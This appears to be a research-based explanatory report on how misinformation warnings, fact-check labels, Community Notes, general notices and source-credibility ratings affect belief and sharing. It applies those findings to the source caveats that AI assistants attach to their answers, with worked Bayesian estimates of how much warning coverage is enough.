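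If effort is the main cause, a written caveat will change behaviour much less than these warnings did, because it adds almost no effort. An assistant could add some effort by leaving out the link, so a user who still wanted the natural-health site would have to search for it.

### Rebuttals and forewarnings

Labels and caveats also differ in how much they contradict a claim. A rebuttal tells people that a particular claim is wrong, usually after they have seen it, while a forewarning tells them beforehand that they may see something misleading. In *How to Unring the Bell* (2018), a meta-analysis of attempts to correct misinformation, Walter and Murphy found an average effect of r = .38 for rebuttals and r = .16 for forewarnings.

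Here r is the correlation between receiving a correction and believing the misinformation less. It would be 0 if corrections made no difference and 1 if they accounted for all the variation in belief. For example, a study might have two groups of equal size, one corrected and one not, with half of all the people believing a false claim. An r of .38 would then mean that 69% of the uncorrected group and 31% of the corrected group believed it. With an r of .16, the figures would be 58% and 42%.

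The rebuttals and forewarnings mostly come from different experiments with different stories and participants, which weakens the comparison. Walter and Murphy also found that corrections worked far better on misinformation invented by researchers (r = .48) than on real-world misinformation (r = .14). An r of .38 may therefore be too high for the health claims that users encounter.

The turmeric caveat is a forewarning. Before the user reads the natural-health site, the assistant tells them that some of the site's claims go further than the evidence. To write a rebuttal instead, the assistant would have to name a claim, such as that turmeric rebuilds cartilage, and explain why the evidence doesn't support it. This takes more work and knowledge, and it covers only the claims the assistant chooses.

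### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, shows how warnings work outside surveys. Volunteers write short corrections with sources, and X displays a note under a post if enough raters with different political views find it helpful.

Survey experiments on community notes give results like those for labels. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* describes one in which Kankham and Hou showed people misleading posts with either a note or links to related news articles. Both lowered belief compared with a control group. Notes worked better on rumours of good news, and articles on rumours of bad news, though *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), a review, describes the two as equally effective overall. This suggests that an AI assistant can lower belief in a bad article about as much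 by pointing to a better one as by disputing it.

Data from X itself show what people do with posts, not whether they believe them, and the findings seem contradictory at first. Chuai and colleagues estimated that displaying a note on a misleading post reduced its spread by 61% on average. In a later analysis, they found that introducing the note system had not significantly reduced engagement with misleading posts.

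Both results can be true, because a note can only affect what happens after it appears. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies disinformation, reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note, while most views and engagement come in the first hours. An assistant's caveat avoids this delay because it appears with the source.

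Public notes also affect the people who post misinformation. X shows a note to the public once its helpfulness score reaches 0.4, so posts with notes just above and just below that score should be otherwise similar. Researchers used this cut-off to study 264,600 posts, according to the University of Rochester. They found that public notes prompt people to retract their misleading posts, often quickly (INFORMS, *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?*, 2026). An assistant's caveat can't have this effect, because the website's owner never sees it.

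*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* reports that notes also lead to angrier replies, and that some accounts gain likes and followers after receiving one. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) describes the overall effect on the spread of misinformation as moderately positive, but cites signs that the system works less well on polarising topics and on claims that take more effort to refute.

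X began letting AI accounts write Community Notes in late 2025. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which analysed data up to March 2026, reports that 27 had enrolled. Their notes are more like an assistant's caveats than anything human fact-checkers write. But human raters decide which of these notes the public sees, whereas nobody checks an assistant's caveat before the user reads it.

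### From a label on a claim to a caveat on a source

A fact-check label disputes one claim, while a caveat usually casts doubt on a whole source. A reader who sees "Rated false" under a headline knows which belief to drop, but one who learns that a natural-health site sometimes exaggerates still has to work out which of its statements to doubt. If a fifth of the site's claims are false, her belief in each one should drop only a little.

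Martel and Rand's 27.6% is probably too high an estimate for a typical caveat, because their participants saw a verdict directly on the claim they were judging, from a separate organisation that hadn't promoted the post. The finding that even distrustful people respond to a warning is more likely to carry over to caveats, since several of the proposed explanations apply to any specific warning that people notice. A caveat that gives a reason will probably also work better than a vague one, because reasons help with both labels and notes.

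Spillover could also reduce a caveat's benefit, and so could time, if the user forgets the warning but remembers the claim.

An assistant can make its caveat more like a fact-check label by attaching it to a specific claim. If it repeats the site's statement that turmeric rebuilds cartilage, it can say in the same sentence that the statement is unsupported. The user then gets the correction even if she never opens the site.

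## What do warnings do to the sources left unmarked?

A warning on some sources can raise people's trust in the ones without a warning, which is called the implied truth effect. In the experiment that shows this most clearly, people said they would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines when none had labels. When researchers labelled most of the false headlines, the figure fell to 16.1% for the labelled ones but rose to 36.2% for the false ones left unlabelled. General warnings, which don't say which source is unreliable, tend instead to lower trust in reliable sources too.

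Assistants risk both. They leave most unreliable sources unmarked, and some, like ChatGPT, also show a general warning with every answer.

### Unlabelled headlines beside labelled ones

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports one experiment on belief and one on sharing, both with Americans recruited online. In the belief experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them true. One group saw no labels, while the other saw half of the false headlines labeled "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", the wording Facebook used at the time.

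These labels had little effect on the headlines they marked or on the ones they didn't. On a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate), false headlines averaged 0.220 when there were no labels. In the group with labels, labelled false headlines averaged 0.187 and unlabelled ones 0.229. True headlines, which were never labelled, rose from 0.530 to 0.542. Both rises were tiny, at about 0.01, but the labels lowered the ratings of the false headlines they marked by only about 0.03. Comments from participants suggest that many of them hadn't noticed the label or didn't know what it meant.

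The sharing experiment used a prominent label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. Its 1,568 participants all had social media accounts and were willing to share political content. Each saw 16 false and 16 true headlines and said whether they would consider sharing each one. The researchers told everyone that Snopes, a fact-checking website, had checked 75% of the headlines. One group saw no labels, a second saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines, and a third saw those labels plus "TRUE" on 12 of the true headlines.

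| Headlines people would consider sharing | No labels | "FALSE" labels only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, labelled | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unlabelled | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unlabelled | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, labelled | – | – | 46.0% |

In the group that saw only "FALSE" labels, 38.3% of people said afterwards that the unlabelled headlines had been checked and verified. The researchers had told them that an unlabelled headline might be true or might be unchecked, but only 6.3% gave that answer, which they had to write in because the survey didn't offer it as an option.

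People had good reason to trust the unlabelled headlines more, because 16 of the 20 were true, compared with half of all the headlines. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that people "will reasonably make this inference". The inference did harm only because people also applied it to the four false headlines that had no label.

The "FALSE" labels still helped overall. Across labelled and unlabelled headlines, they cut sharing of false headlines from 29.8% to 21.1%, while sharing of true ones rose. Sharing discernment, the gap between the two rates, grew from 11.1 to 23.4 percentage points. But the researchers had labelled three-quarters of the false headlines, and assistants gave warnings far less often in the audits of election answers and online shops.

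Pennycook and colleagues also point out that platforms usually label only blatant falsehoods, so the labels may make subtler material look better. An assistant could create the same problem by warning about an obviously fake shop but not about a partisan site posing as a local newspaper.

### Marking the true headlines as well

Adding "TRUE" labels removed the implied truth effect. Among people who saw both "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels, the sharing rate for unlabelled false headlines was 26.9%, slightly below the 29.8% in the group without labels. Only 16.0% of those who saw both labels thought the unlabelled headlines had been verified.

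With these labels, people would share only 35.2% of the true headlines that had no label, compared with 40.9% when nothing was labelled. When many headlines say "TRUE", a headline without the mark may look as if it failed a test. An assistant that vouches for well-known sources would probably hurt honest but obscure ones in the same way, such as a new local paper or a small patients' charity.

Even so, the two labels together gave the best result. Sharing of all false headlines fell to 17.0% and sharing of all true ones was 43.3%, a gap of 26.3 points. The "FALSE" labels produced most of the improvement over the unlabelled group, and the "TRUE" labels added about three points.

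*Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (2026) notes that earlier studies have mostly examined corrections of false claims and paid little attention to fact-checks that confirm true ones.

Platforms also have to pay people to check true stories, which is expensive at scale. An assistant can endorse a source at almost no cost, but the endorsement is useful only if it is accurate. Endorsing a source by mistake, as Perplexity did with the unconnected Stüssy shop, is worse than saying nothing about it.

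### What a missing caveat tells the user

Pennycook and colleagues explain the implied truth effect with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief given new evidence. If an assistant marks some unreliable sources, the unmarked sources are, on average, slightly more reliable than the full set. A user who knows this should trust an unmarked source slightly more.

The size of the change depends on three quantities:

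- p, the share of all sources that are unreliable
- t, the assistant's coverage, or the share of unreliable sources that get a caveat
- f, the false-alarm rate, or the share of reliable sources that get a caveat

Unreliable sources without a caveat make up p(1 − t) of all sources, and reliable sources without one make up (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance that an unmarked source is unreliable is the first amount divided by the sum of both:

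P(unreliable | unmarked) = p(1 − t) / [p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose an assistant shows 100 sources, 20 of them unreliable, and never puts a caveat on a reliable one. With 70% coverage, it marks 14 of the 20, so 6 of the 86 unmarked sources (7%) are unreliable. With 20% coverage, it marks only 4, so 16 of the 96 unmarked sources (17%) are unreliable.

The danger is that the user overestimates the share of unreliable sources that the assistant marks. If she assumes it marks 70% when it marks only 20%, she puts the chance that an unmarked source is unreliable at 7% when it is really 17%. Even if every caveat is correct, she has become too confident in the unmarked sources.

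In Podqi's shopping test, a missing warning was weak evidence that an answer was safe. Risky sites appeared in 9% of all answers, and 9% of those answers carried a warning. Assuming no false alarms, an answer without a warning still had an 8.3% chance of containing a risky site. A shopper who assumed that 70% of risky answers carried warnings would put the chance at 2.9%.

False alarms also weaken the inference. If an assistant puts caveats on reliable and unreliable sources equally often, then t equals f and the formula returns p, so an unmarked source is as risky as any other.

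The same reasoning explains why verification marks work. Marking some reliable sources as checked leaves fewer of them unmarked. In the example with 20% coverage, also marking 20% of the reliable sources would leave 16 unreliable and 64 reliable sources unmarked. The risk that an unmarked source is unreliable would then be 20%, the same as before any marks. If the assistant marked 60% of the reliable sources instead, only 32 of them would remain unmarked and the risk would rise to 33%, so the user would be right to be more suspicious of an unmarked source.

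The model doesn't fully explain the sharing experiment, though. The researchers had labelled equal proportions of true and false headlines, so sharing of the unlabelled ones should have returned to its original level, but it fell below that. Pennycook and colleagues take this as a sign that people consider more than accuracy when they decide what to share.

### How much coverage is enough?

If an assistant marks too few unreliable sources, its caveats could do more harm than good. The sharing experiment gives a rough idea of where the line is. A "FALSE" label cut sharing of a headline by 13.7 percentage points, and sharing of each unlabelled false headline rose by 6.4 points. Across all false headlines, the change in points is:

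change in sharing = 6.4(1 − t) − 13.7t

The two effects cancel when t, the share of false headlines with labels, is 6.4/20.1, or about 32%. Below that, labels increase total sharing of false headlines. Sharing would rise by 2.4 points at 20% coverage and by 4.6 points at the 9% in Podqi's test. Pennycook and colleagues put the break-even at one-third, but the ratings in their belief experiment imply a figure nearer a quarter.

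Platforms may well fall below either figure. Rand told Quartz that "most stuff doesn't get labeled", which he called a major practical limitation of warning labels.

But the calculation assumes that the spillover is 6.4 points at every level of coverage, and the researchers measured it at only one. They labelled 75% of the false headlines and told participants that Snopes had checked 75% of all headlines. At 9% coverage, people who knew how rare the labels were would have little reason to trust an unlabelled headline more.

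This follows from Bayes' rule. In the example where 20% of sources are unreliable, a user who assumes 70% coverage lowers by 13 points her estimate of the chance that an unmarked source is unreliable, compared with less than 2 points if she assumes 10% coverage. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be smaller when people believe that most headlines go unchecked.

Correct caveats never do net harm in this model if the user knows the true coverage. Before any caveats, she gives each source an 80% chance of being reliable. With 20% coverage, 4 of the 20 unreliable sources are marked. Her trust in those 4 falls to zero, and her trust in the other 16 rises to 83%. Her average trust in all 20 drops from 80% to 67%.

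A user who overestimates coverage can end up worse off. If she assumes 70%, her trust in each unmarked source rises to 93%. In this model, caveats increase her average trust in unreliable sources if the true coverage is below a simple threshold:

break-even coverage = p × assumed coverage

With p at 20% and assumed coverage at 70%, the threshold is 14%. Coverage of 20% would still help her, but coverage of 9% would leave her trusting unreliable sources more than if the assistant had given no warnings.

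The model favors caveats because it assumes she loses all trust in a marked source, whereas fact-check labels leave most of the belief in place. If a caveat only halved her trust, the break-even would be about 25%.

The coverage users assume therefore matters as much as the coverage the assistant achieves. Users who have never seen the assistant give a caveat have little reason to read anything into a missing one. After seeing a few good caveats, they may conclude that the assistant checks every source, even if it caught those few unreliable sources by luck.

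### Later experiments

Later studies have neither firmly confirmed nor ruled out the implied truth effect. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues showed people nine political headlines, six of them false, and labelled four of the false ones. People rated the unlabelled false headlines 0.02 points more accurate on a four-point scale when the labels said "Disputed", and 0.04 points more accurate when the labels said "Rated false".

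Neither difference was statistically significant. But an early version of Pennycook's study found an effect of 0.03 points, and Clayton and colleagues say their experiment was too imprecise to detect anything that small. Their result is therefore compatible with an effect of that size and with no effect.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) also found no significant spillover in two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. In one experiment, the researchers compared how people rated true headlines when every false headline was labelled "False" and when there were no labels. Because the first group saw labels on all the false headlines, the comparison couldn't show whether an unlabelled one gains credibility when others are labelled. The researchers also hadn't planned the comparison in advance.

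Their other tests used "AI-generated" labels. In the second experiment, unlabelled headlines scored 0.04 points higher on a six-point scale when other headlines had these labels, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.11. The effect in Pennycook's belief experiment would be about 0.06 points on that scale, well within this margin.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found a clearer spillover with images. They showed 1,354 people in the US and EU news posts with true or false claims, illustrated with human-made or AI-generated images. Participants who saw "AI-Generated" labels on images were more likely to believe false claims that came with unlabelled, human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims that came with AI-generated images, most of which had labels.

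The labels indicated only how the image was made, but people treated them as a judgment of whether the claim was true. This slightly improved their accuracy on false claims with AI-generated images, from 82.1% without a label to 84.9% with one. Overall, though, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

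This suggests that people may infer more from a caveat than it literally means, though it is not a direct replication because the labels didn't mark anything as false. If an assistant notes that one health site sells supplements, the user may assume the other sites are accurate as well as free of commercial interests.

The effect on belief is probably real but small. The only large effect appeared in the sharing experiment, which used the most conspicuous labels, and no other study here repeated that test.

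### Warnings that cover everything

A general warning gives people a reason to doubt everything they see, including trustworthy sources. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024), in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, found this in the last of three experiments with a total of 3,196 people. Participants saw imitation search pages about Covid-19 with ten results each. They clicked the result they would use to answer the question, then rated their trust in one or more results.

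In all three experiments, people rarely clicked a false result, and seeing one didn't reduce their trust in the accurate results around it.

The third experiment, with 1,200 people, added banners to the top of the page. Some people saw a banner used by Google, which said the results were changing quickly. Others saw one that said the sources' reputations were unknown, and the rest saw no banner. The searches covered questions that medical sources disagreed on, such as whether wearing two masks is worthwhile.

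The banner about sources lowered average trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47 on a five-point scale. Google's wording had no measurable effect, perhaps because it didn't tell people that anything was wrong with the sources.

We don't know whether the banner about sources also protected people from false results. Trust in false results fell by a similar amount, but the experiment had too few ratings to rule out chance. People also trusted these results so little to begin with that the ratings could hardly go lower. Without a reliable figure for false results, we can't tell whether the banner improved or worsened discernment.

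The loss of trust in accurate results may also have been reasonable. The researchers deliberately attached little-known websites to the results, so the banner's statement that people didn't know the sources' reputations was true. A careful reader might well trust an unfamiliar website less after being reminded of this.

Clayton and colleagues gave some people a general warning about misleading articles before showing them any headlines. The warning was modelled on one Facebook had used and included tips for spotting false news. Among people who saw no fact-check labels, it lowered accuracy ratings by 0.08 points on the four-point scale for false headlines and by 0.12 for true ones. This difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the warning helped people tell true headlines from false ones. A "Rated false" label lowered ratings of the headline it marked by 0.34 points, about four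 times the general warning's effect on false headlines.

Clayton and colleagues compare the general warning's effect on true headlines to "tainted truth", a finding from eyewitness research that witnesses warned about misinformation sometimes overcorrect and reject true details. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Hoes and colleagues found that three strategies against misinformation reduced belief in false information but also made people more suspicious of authentic information.

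Some general warnings have done better. Williams-Ceci and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epstein and colleagues alerted people that their search results were biased. The alerts reduced the influence of those results on how much people trusted political candidates. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also report that YouTube videos describing the hallmarks of misinformation made viewers better at telling accurate from inaccurate content.

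The difference may come from what the warnings covered. In Epstein's experiment the search pages were biased, so doubting the whole page was the right response. On the Covid-19 pages, at least nine of the ten results were accurate, so the same response mostly hurt good sources. The videos showed people what to look for instead of encouraging them to doubt everything.

A general warning raises p, the user's estimate of the share of sources that are unreliable, without telling her which ones. If it raises p from 20% to 30%, her trust in every source falls by ten percentage points.

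### One caveat or a notice under every answer

When an assistant puts a caveat on one source in a list, the implied truth effect is the more likely spillover. An unlabeled post on social media may just be one that nobody has checked, but in the turmeric example the assistant chose and described all three sites, so the user has more reason to think it assessed them all. If the arthritis charity takes money from a supplement maker and the assistant missed it, the caveat on the natural-health site may make the charity look more trustworthy.

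The effect of a mark seems to depend on what surrounds it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with identical, human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling people that a profile was AI-written lowered their trust in it only when they thought they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles.

A caveat on one source could also have the opposite effect if it surprises the user. Suppose she had assumed that only 5% of the sources the assistant recommends are unreliable, and the caveat leads her to raise that estimate to 20%. Even if she assumes that the assistant marks 70% of unreliable sources, she now puts the chance that each of the other two sites is unreliable at 7%, up from 5%. The headline experiments can't show how often this happens, because people who have to judge a series of headlines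 probably expect some of them to be false.

An assistant might limit the implied truth effect by saying what it hasn't checked, such as who funds the other two sites. Like verification marks, this would stop the user from mistaking an unchecked source for an approved one. It would also be easier to do honestly than vouching for sites the assistant knows little about.

A standing notice under every answer, if it has any effect, is more likely to cause general distrust, because a notice that never changes can't help the user tell good sources from bad ones. Clayton's participants saw the general warning once, just before they rated the headlines, whereas a regular user sees the assistant's notice hundreds of times and probably stops noticing it. The notice therefore probably reduces trust in good sources less than Clayton's warning did, and any protection from bad ones is probably smaller too.

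Many users will see both a general warning and specific labels, and Clayton and colleagues tested that combination too. The general warning didn't make the labels more effective. Compared with people who saw neither, people who saw both rated unlabelled false headlines about the same (within about 0.01 points) and true headlines 0.03 to 0.05 points higher. The two spillovers may have cancelled each other out, but differences this small could easily be chance.

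## Do ratings of a whole source change what people read and believe?

Ratings of whole sources seem to do little to change what people read. When researchers added ratings to people's own browsers for three to four weeks, they found no average change in reading or belief. But in one survey that put sources' star ratings on headlines, people became less willing to share the false ones.

A source rating resembles an assistant's caveat more closely than a fact-check label does, because it covers a whole website.

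### What a NewsGuard score measures

*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) lists the nine criteria NewsGuard used in 2020. Five are about how a site handles information, including whether it avoids deceptive headlines, and four are about how open it is about its owners, advertising and staff.

The score is a poor guide to any one article, because an accurate weather report and an invented cancer cure on the same site get the same number. In principle, a site that keeps publishing false content could still score 78 by passing the other eight criteria, though it would probably also lose points for gathering information badly.

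Unreliable sites also publish many true stories. In *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) fact-checked 120 headlines that survey participants had found believable, all from hyperpartisan and fake-news sites. They rated 65 entirely true and 34 at least partly false, and couldn't settle the other 21. A reader who dismissed all 120 because of their source would reject about two true headlines for every one with a known falsehood.

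The advantage of rating sources is scale. A single rating covers everything an outlet publishes, including articles that no fact-checker has read yet.

### Ratings in people's own browsers

In the summer of 2020, Aslett and colleagues encouraged a random subset of participants in a US survey to install NewsGuard's browser extension. The extension put a shield beside links in search results and social media feeds, green for reliable sites and red for unreliable ones. In all, 3,337 people answered both the first and second surveys, and 968 let the researchers record which websites they visited. The experiment ran for three to four weeks, until NewsGuard began charging for the extension on 1 July and the shields stopped showing reliability to people who didn't pay.

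The ratings made no measurable difference on average. People who were offered the extension visited unreliable sites about as often as people who weren't, and their trust in the media didn't change. Participants also judged ten widely shared statements about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, and the ratings didn't change belief in the six false ones or the four true ones. The estimated effects were all below 0.08 standard deviations for browsing and 0.03 for belief. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small.

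More than 65% of participants with browsing records hadn't visited any unreliable news sites in the two to three weeks before the experiment, so most had little to avoid. Participants may also have rarely seen the shields, because the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages.

The ratings may have helped the people whose news was least reliable. Among the tenth of participants with the lowest-scoring news, the average score of what they read rose by 5.4% during the experiment and by 8.6% in the two weeks after it. For someone whose news averaged 60 points, a 5.4% rise is about three points.

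This evidence is weak because a tenth of 968 is only about 97 people, and the researchers hadn't planned to analyse this group separately. The larger rise after the ratings disappeared could mean that people had learned which sites to avoid, or it could be noise. The researchers also measured news quality with NewsGuard's own scores, so a rise means that people followed the ratings, not necessarily that they read more accurate articles.

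In its headline announcing the study, NewsGuard (2022) said that its ratings help "those most exposed to misinformation". It did mention the lack of an average effect, but it described the 8.6% rise as occurring in the second two weeks of access, when free access had already ended. It also cited a 2019 survey by Gallup and the Knight Foundation in which 63% of the extension's users said they would be less likely to share stories from red-rated sites. People's predictions about their own behavior are much weaker evidence than browsing records.

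### Showing who published a headline

Simply making the publisher more visible doesn't seem to help readers much. Dias and colleagues showed 562 Americans 24 headlines, half of them true, in the style of Facebook posts. One group saw no publisher, another saw the publisher's web address in small grey text, and a third saw a large banner with the publisher's logo. All three groups were about equally good at telling true headlines from false ones, and a second experiment with 1,845 people found no benefit from the banner.

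People often learned nothing new from the publisher's name, because headlines that seemed believable without it mostly came from outlets they trusted. The correlation was .73 for these 24 headlines and about .5 in a broader set of 600. In a further experiment with 2,007 people, naming the publisher lowered belief in plausible headlines from distrusted outlets and raised belief in implausible headlines from trusted ones, but didn't otherwise change judgements.

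*Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) did find an effect, using popular articles less than 48 hours old. Participants were 7 percentage points less likely to rate an article from a low-quality site as true when they read it on the site than when they read the text without its source. When participants saw only the headline and opening lines, naming the source made them 6 points less likely to rate such an article as true.

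The researchers suggest that a web page gives readers extra clues, such as amateurish design or odd advertisements, and that earlier studies missed the effect because they showed only headlines. Their results for low-quality sites only weakly support this, because most of the effect appeared with the headline alone. The explanation fits mainstream outlets better, because reading the article on the outlet's site raised belief by 4.3 points, while naming the outlet beside a headline had no significant effect.

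### Stars and credibility scores

A rating shows a publisher's reputation to readers who wouldn't know it from the name. *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts* (Celadin, Capraro and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,627 Americans saw 24 headlines and said how likely they would be to share each one. For half the headlines, some participants also saw a rating of the source from one to five stars. They were told that the ratings came either from eight fact-checkers or from 970 members of the public.

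Fact-checkers' ratings lowered willingness to share false headlines by 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the public's ratings lowered it by 0.042. Neither affected willingness to share true headlines.

Unrated false headlines also fell, by 0.064 when the other ratings came from fact-checkers. This is the opposite of the implied truth effect. Celadin and colleagues think the stars reminded people to consider accuracy in general. Another possible reason is that good and bad sources both had stars, so a missing rating didn't look like approval. In Pennycook and colleagues' experiment, the implied truth effect disappeared once true headlines had labels too, which fits this explanation.

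The experiment probably makes source ratings look more useful than they are. Every false headline came from a site known for fabricating or grossly distorting news, and every true one came from a highly reliable outlet. Knowing the source was therefore enough to tell whether a headline was true, which wasn't the case for the 120 headlines that Dias and colleagues checked.

Prike, Butler and Ecker (2024), in *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*, tested credibility scores on unfamiliar accounts. Their 415 participants used a simulated social network with 80 posts, each making a true or false claim, such as that the unicorn is Scotland's national animal (true). Participants who saw a score from 0 to 100 on every account believed more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones than the others did, and they liked and shared fewer false posts.

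These scores can't fully explain the result, because they were a poor guide to the truth. Accounts that posted false claims averaged 42 and accounts that posted true ones averaged 55, with a wide overlap. Participants in this group also had their own credibility scores, which tended to fall when they liked or shared something false. In all groups, every post had comments below it that correctly stated whether the claim was true. Participants in this group may have read those comments more carefully to protect their own scores, an incentive that an assistant's caveat doesn't give users.

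Low ratings of a source may change belief in its articles more than high ratings do. Celadin and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim, Moravec and Dennis that found this, but Prike and colleagues describe that study's results as mixed, with a significant effect on belief in only one of its two experiments and none on liking or sharing.

### Labels on state-controlled media

Several platforms have labelled outlets that a government funds or controls. These labels give a fact about the source but don't indicate whether its stories are true, much like a caveat that a health site sells supplements.

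*State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation* (Nassetta and Gross, 2020) tested YouTube's label on RT, a Russian state broadcaster. In the first experiment, the label was a light grey box under the video, and people who saw it were no more likely to know that the Russian government funds RT than people who didn't. YouTube then made the box blue. In the second experiment, 51% of people who saw the blue box knew about the funding, compared with 36% of those who saw the grey one. When the researchers put the same words on the screen before and after the video, 64% knew.

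The second video claimed that elite media were inventing stories about Russian interference in the 2020 US election. Without a label, it lowered trust in mainstream news outlets by 5%. With the blue label, trust fell less, and with the on-screen label, it was about the same as among people who watched a birdwatching video. But people who saw the blue label watched on YouTube, while the others watched inside the survey, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

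Twitter's "state-affiliated media" tag had no measurable effect in an experiment reported in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* (Betzer, Booth and colleagues, 2025). In May 2022, the researchers showed 16 tweets to 2,555 Americans. Six came from the Global Times, a Chinese state outlet that only 12.6% of participants had heard of. Some people saw these six tweets with the small grey tag, which named China, Serbia or no country. Others saw fact-check labels on the false tweets.

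| Mark on the tweets | Average belief in the outlet's false tweets (1 to 4) | Participants who recalled only that kind of mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.92 | – |
| "China state-affiliated media" | 1.99 | 14.6% |
| "Serbia state-affiliated media" | 1.98 | 31.3% |
| "State-affiliated media" | 1.92 | 25.2% |
| Fact-check label | 1.73 | 52.1% |

Few people noticed the grey tags. In the China group, 14.6% said they had seen a state-media tag, but so did 11% of participants who were shown no tags or labels. (One of the China group's tweets was mistakenly shown without its tag.) The fact-check labels were larger and blue, and they appeared directly below the tweet. They lowered belief in the false tweets but not trust in the Global Times, so readers seem to have blamed the tweet rather than the outlet for each falsehood.

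Some people may have taken the tag as a recommendation. A third of participants said they trusted state-affiliated media at least moderately, and these people rated false tweets about 0.12 points more accurate when the tags named China or Serbia. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, but *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling* (Moravec, Collis and Wolczynski, 2023) reports a related result. Facebook's labels reduced engagement only if users noticed them and disliked the country named. For a well-liked country such as Canada, a label might even increase engagement.

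Evidence from the platforms is more favourable to the labels. Betzer and colleagues cite a study by Liang and colleagues in which sharing of Chinese state media appeared to fall after Twitter introduced its labels. They also cite reports that engagement with state media rose after Twitter dropped the labels in April 2023. But Twitter had changed owners six months earlier, so other changes to the site could explain the rise.

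Platforms also leave many posts unlabelled. *Facebook Failing to Label Posts Containing Russian Propaganda About Ukraine* (Ahmed, 2022) reports that 91% of such posts had no label. Ahmed runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that did the count.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ partly in how often people encountered unreliable sources. Celadin and colleagues showed everyone 12 false headlines in one sitting, while most people in the browser experiment had gone weeks without visiting an unreliable site. If a red shield prevented one in ten visits to such sites, someone who made 5% of her news visits to them would cut that share to 4.5%, and fewer than 12% of the participants had a share that high to begin with. A rating can therefore influence the people who see it and still barely change the average across all participants.

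They also measured different behaviour. Celadin and colleagues note that people often share things without much thought, so a reminder can easily change their minds. Sharing is also public, and Aslett and colleagues suggest that people may worry about their reputation when sharing something false but not when reading it. Users normally read an assistant's answers in private, so the browser experiment is probably the better guide to how they will respond to caveats.

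Even a label on a famous outlet can tell people something new. In a YouGov survey for NewsGuard (2023), 79% of Americans failed to identify the Russian government as the controller of RT. A rating should have more effect when people don't know the outlet, but the tags in Betzer and colleagues' experiment had no effect even though almost nobody knew the Global Times, perhaps because participants didn't notice the tags.

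The most important difference for assistants may be how plausible a claim already looks. Ratings add little to a headline that readers would doubt anyway. But an assistant restates a site's claims in fluent prose, so a user who doesn't open the link never sees the lurid headline or crude design. This may make a weak claim look plausible, and a caveat about its source would then give the user information missing from the answer. However, the user may also doubt true claims from the same site, as readers did with plausible headlines from distrusted outlets.

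### Ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini

NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its browser extension would display a score beside each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites. When ChatGPT cited TASS, a Russian state-owned news agency, in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, the extension showed a score of 15 out of 100 and the advice to "proceed with maximum caution".

The announcement gives no data on whether users notice the scores, open fewer bad links or believe fewer false claims. In some ways the setting is better than the one Aslett and colleagues studied. Users are likely to look at the answer to their own question for more than a few seconds, and the score appears next to the source that supports the answer. The score also doesn't depend on the assistant detecting and mentioning a problem, because an outside company sets it.

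The extension probably won't reach many of the people who need it most. It costs $4.95 a month, and people who pay to check their sources are unlikely to be the heaviest readers of unreliable news. It covers about 13,000 sites, but most of the domains in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit of assistants' citations appeared only once, and many of those obscure sites probably have no score. A user might take a missing score to mean that nothing is wrong.

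### Who should rate sources?

Outlets have a reason to object to poor ratings or unwelcome labels. When Facebook labelled the broadcaster RT as state-controlled, an RT spokeswoman called the decision "the definition of a technological dictatorship", according to The Moscow Times' *Pro Kremlin Outlets in the Crosshairs as Facebook Starts Labeling State Media* (2020). The objection is weak because the label was accurate.

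Twitter's treatment of NPR, the American public broadcaster, is a better reason for concern. In April 2023, Twitter gave NPR the "state-affiliated media" label it had used for outlets such as the Global Times, and NPR left the site. Betzer and colleagues point out that some outlets with government funding remain editorially independent. A platform that ignores the difference between state funding and state control can use the label to discredit a news organisation, and readers can't tell from the label that the standard has changed.

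Political bias is harder to prove or rule out. NewsGuard calls its criteria apolitical, and in 2020 its red-rated sites included Gateway Pundit on the right and Daily Kos on the left, while CNN and Fox News were both green. Neither a few examples nor average scores can settle whether its journalists treat both sides equally. A fairer check would be to remove the outlets' names from a random sample of articles, have people of different politics fact-check them, and compare the results with the ratings.

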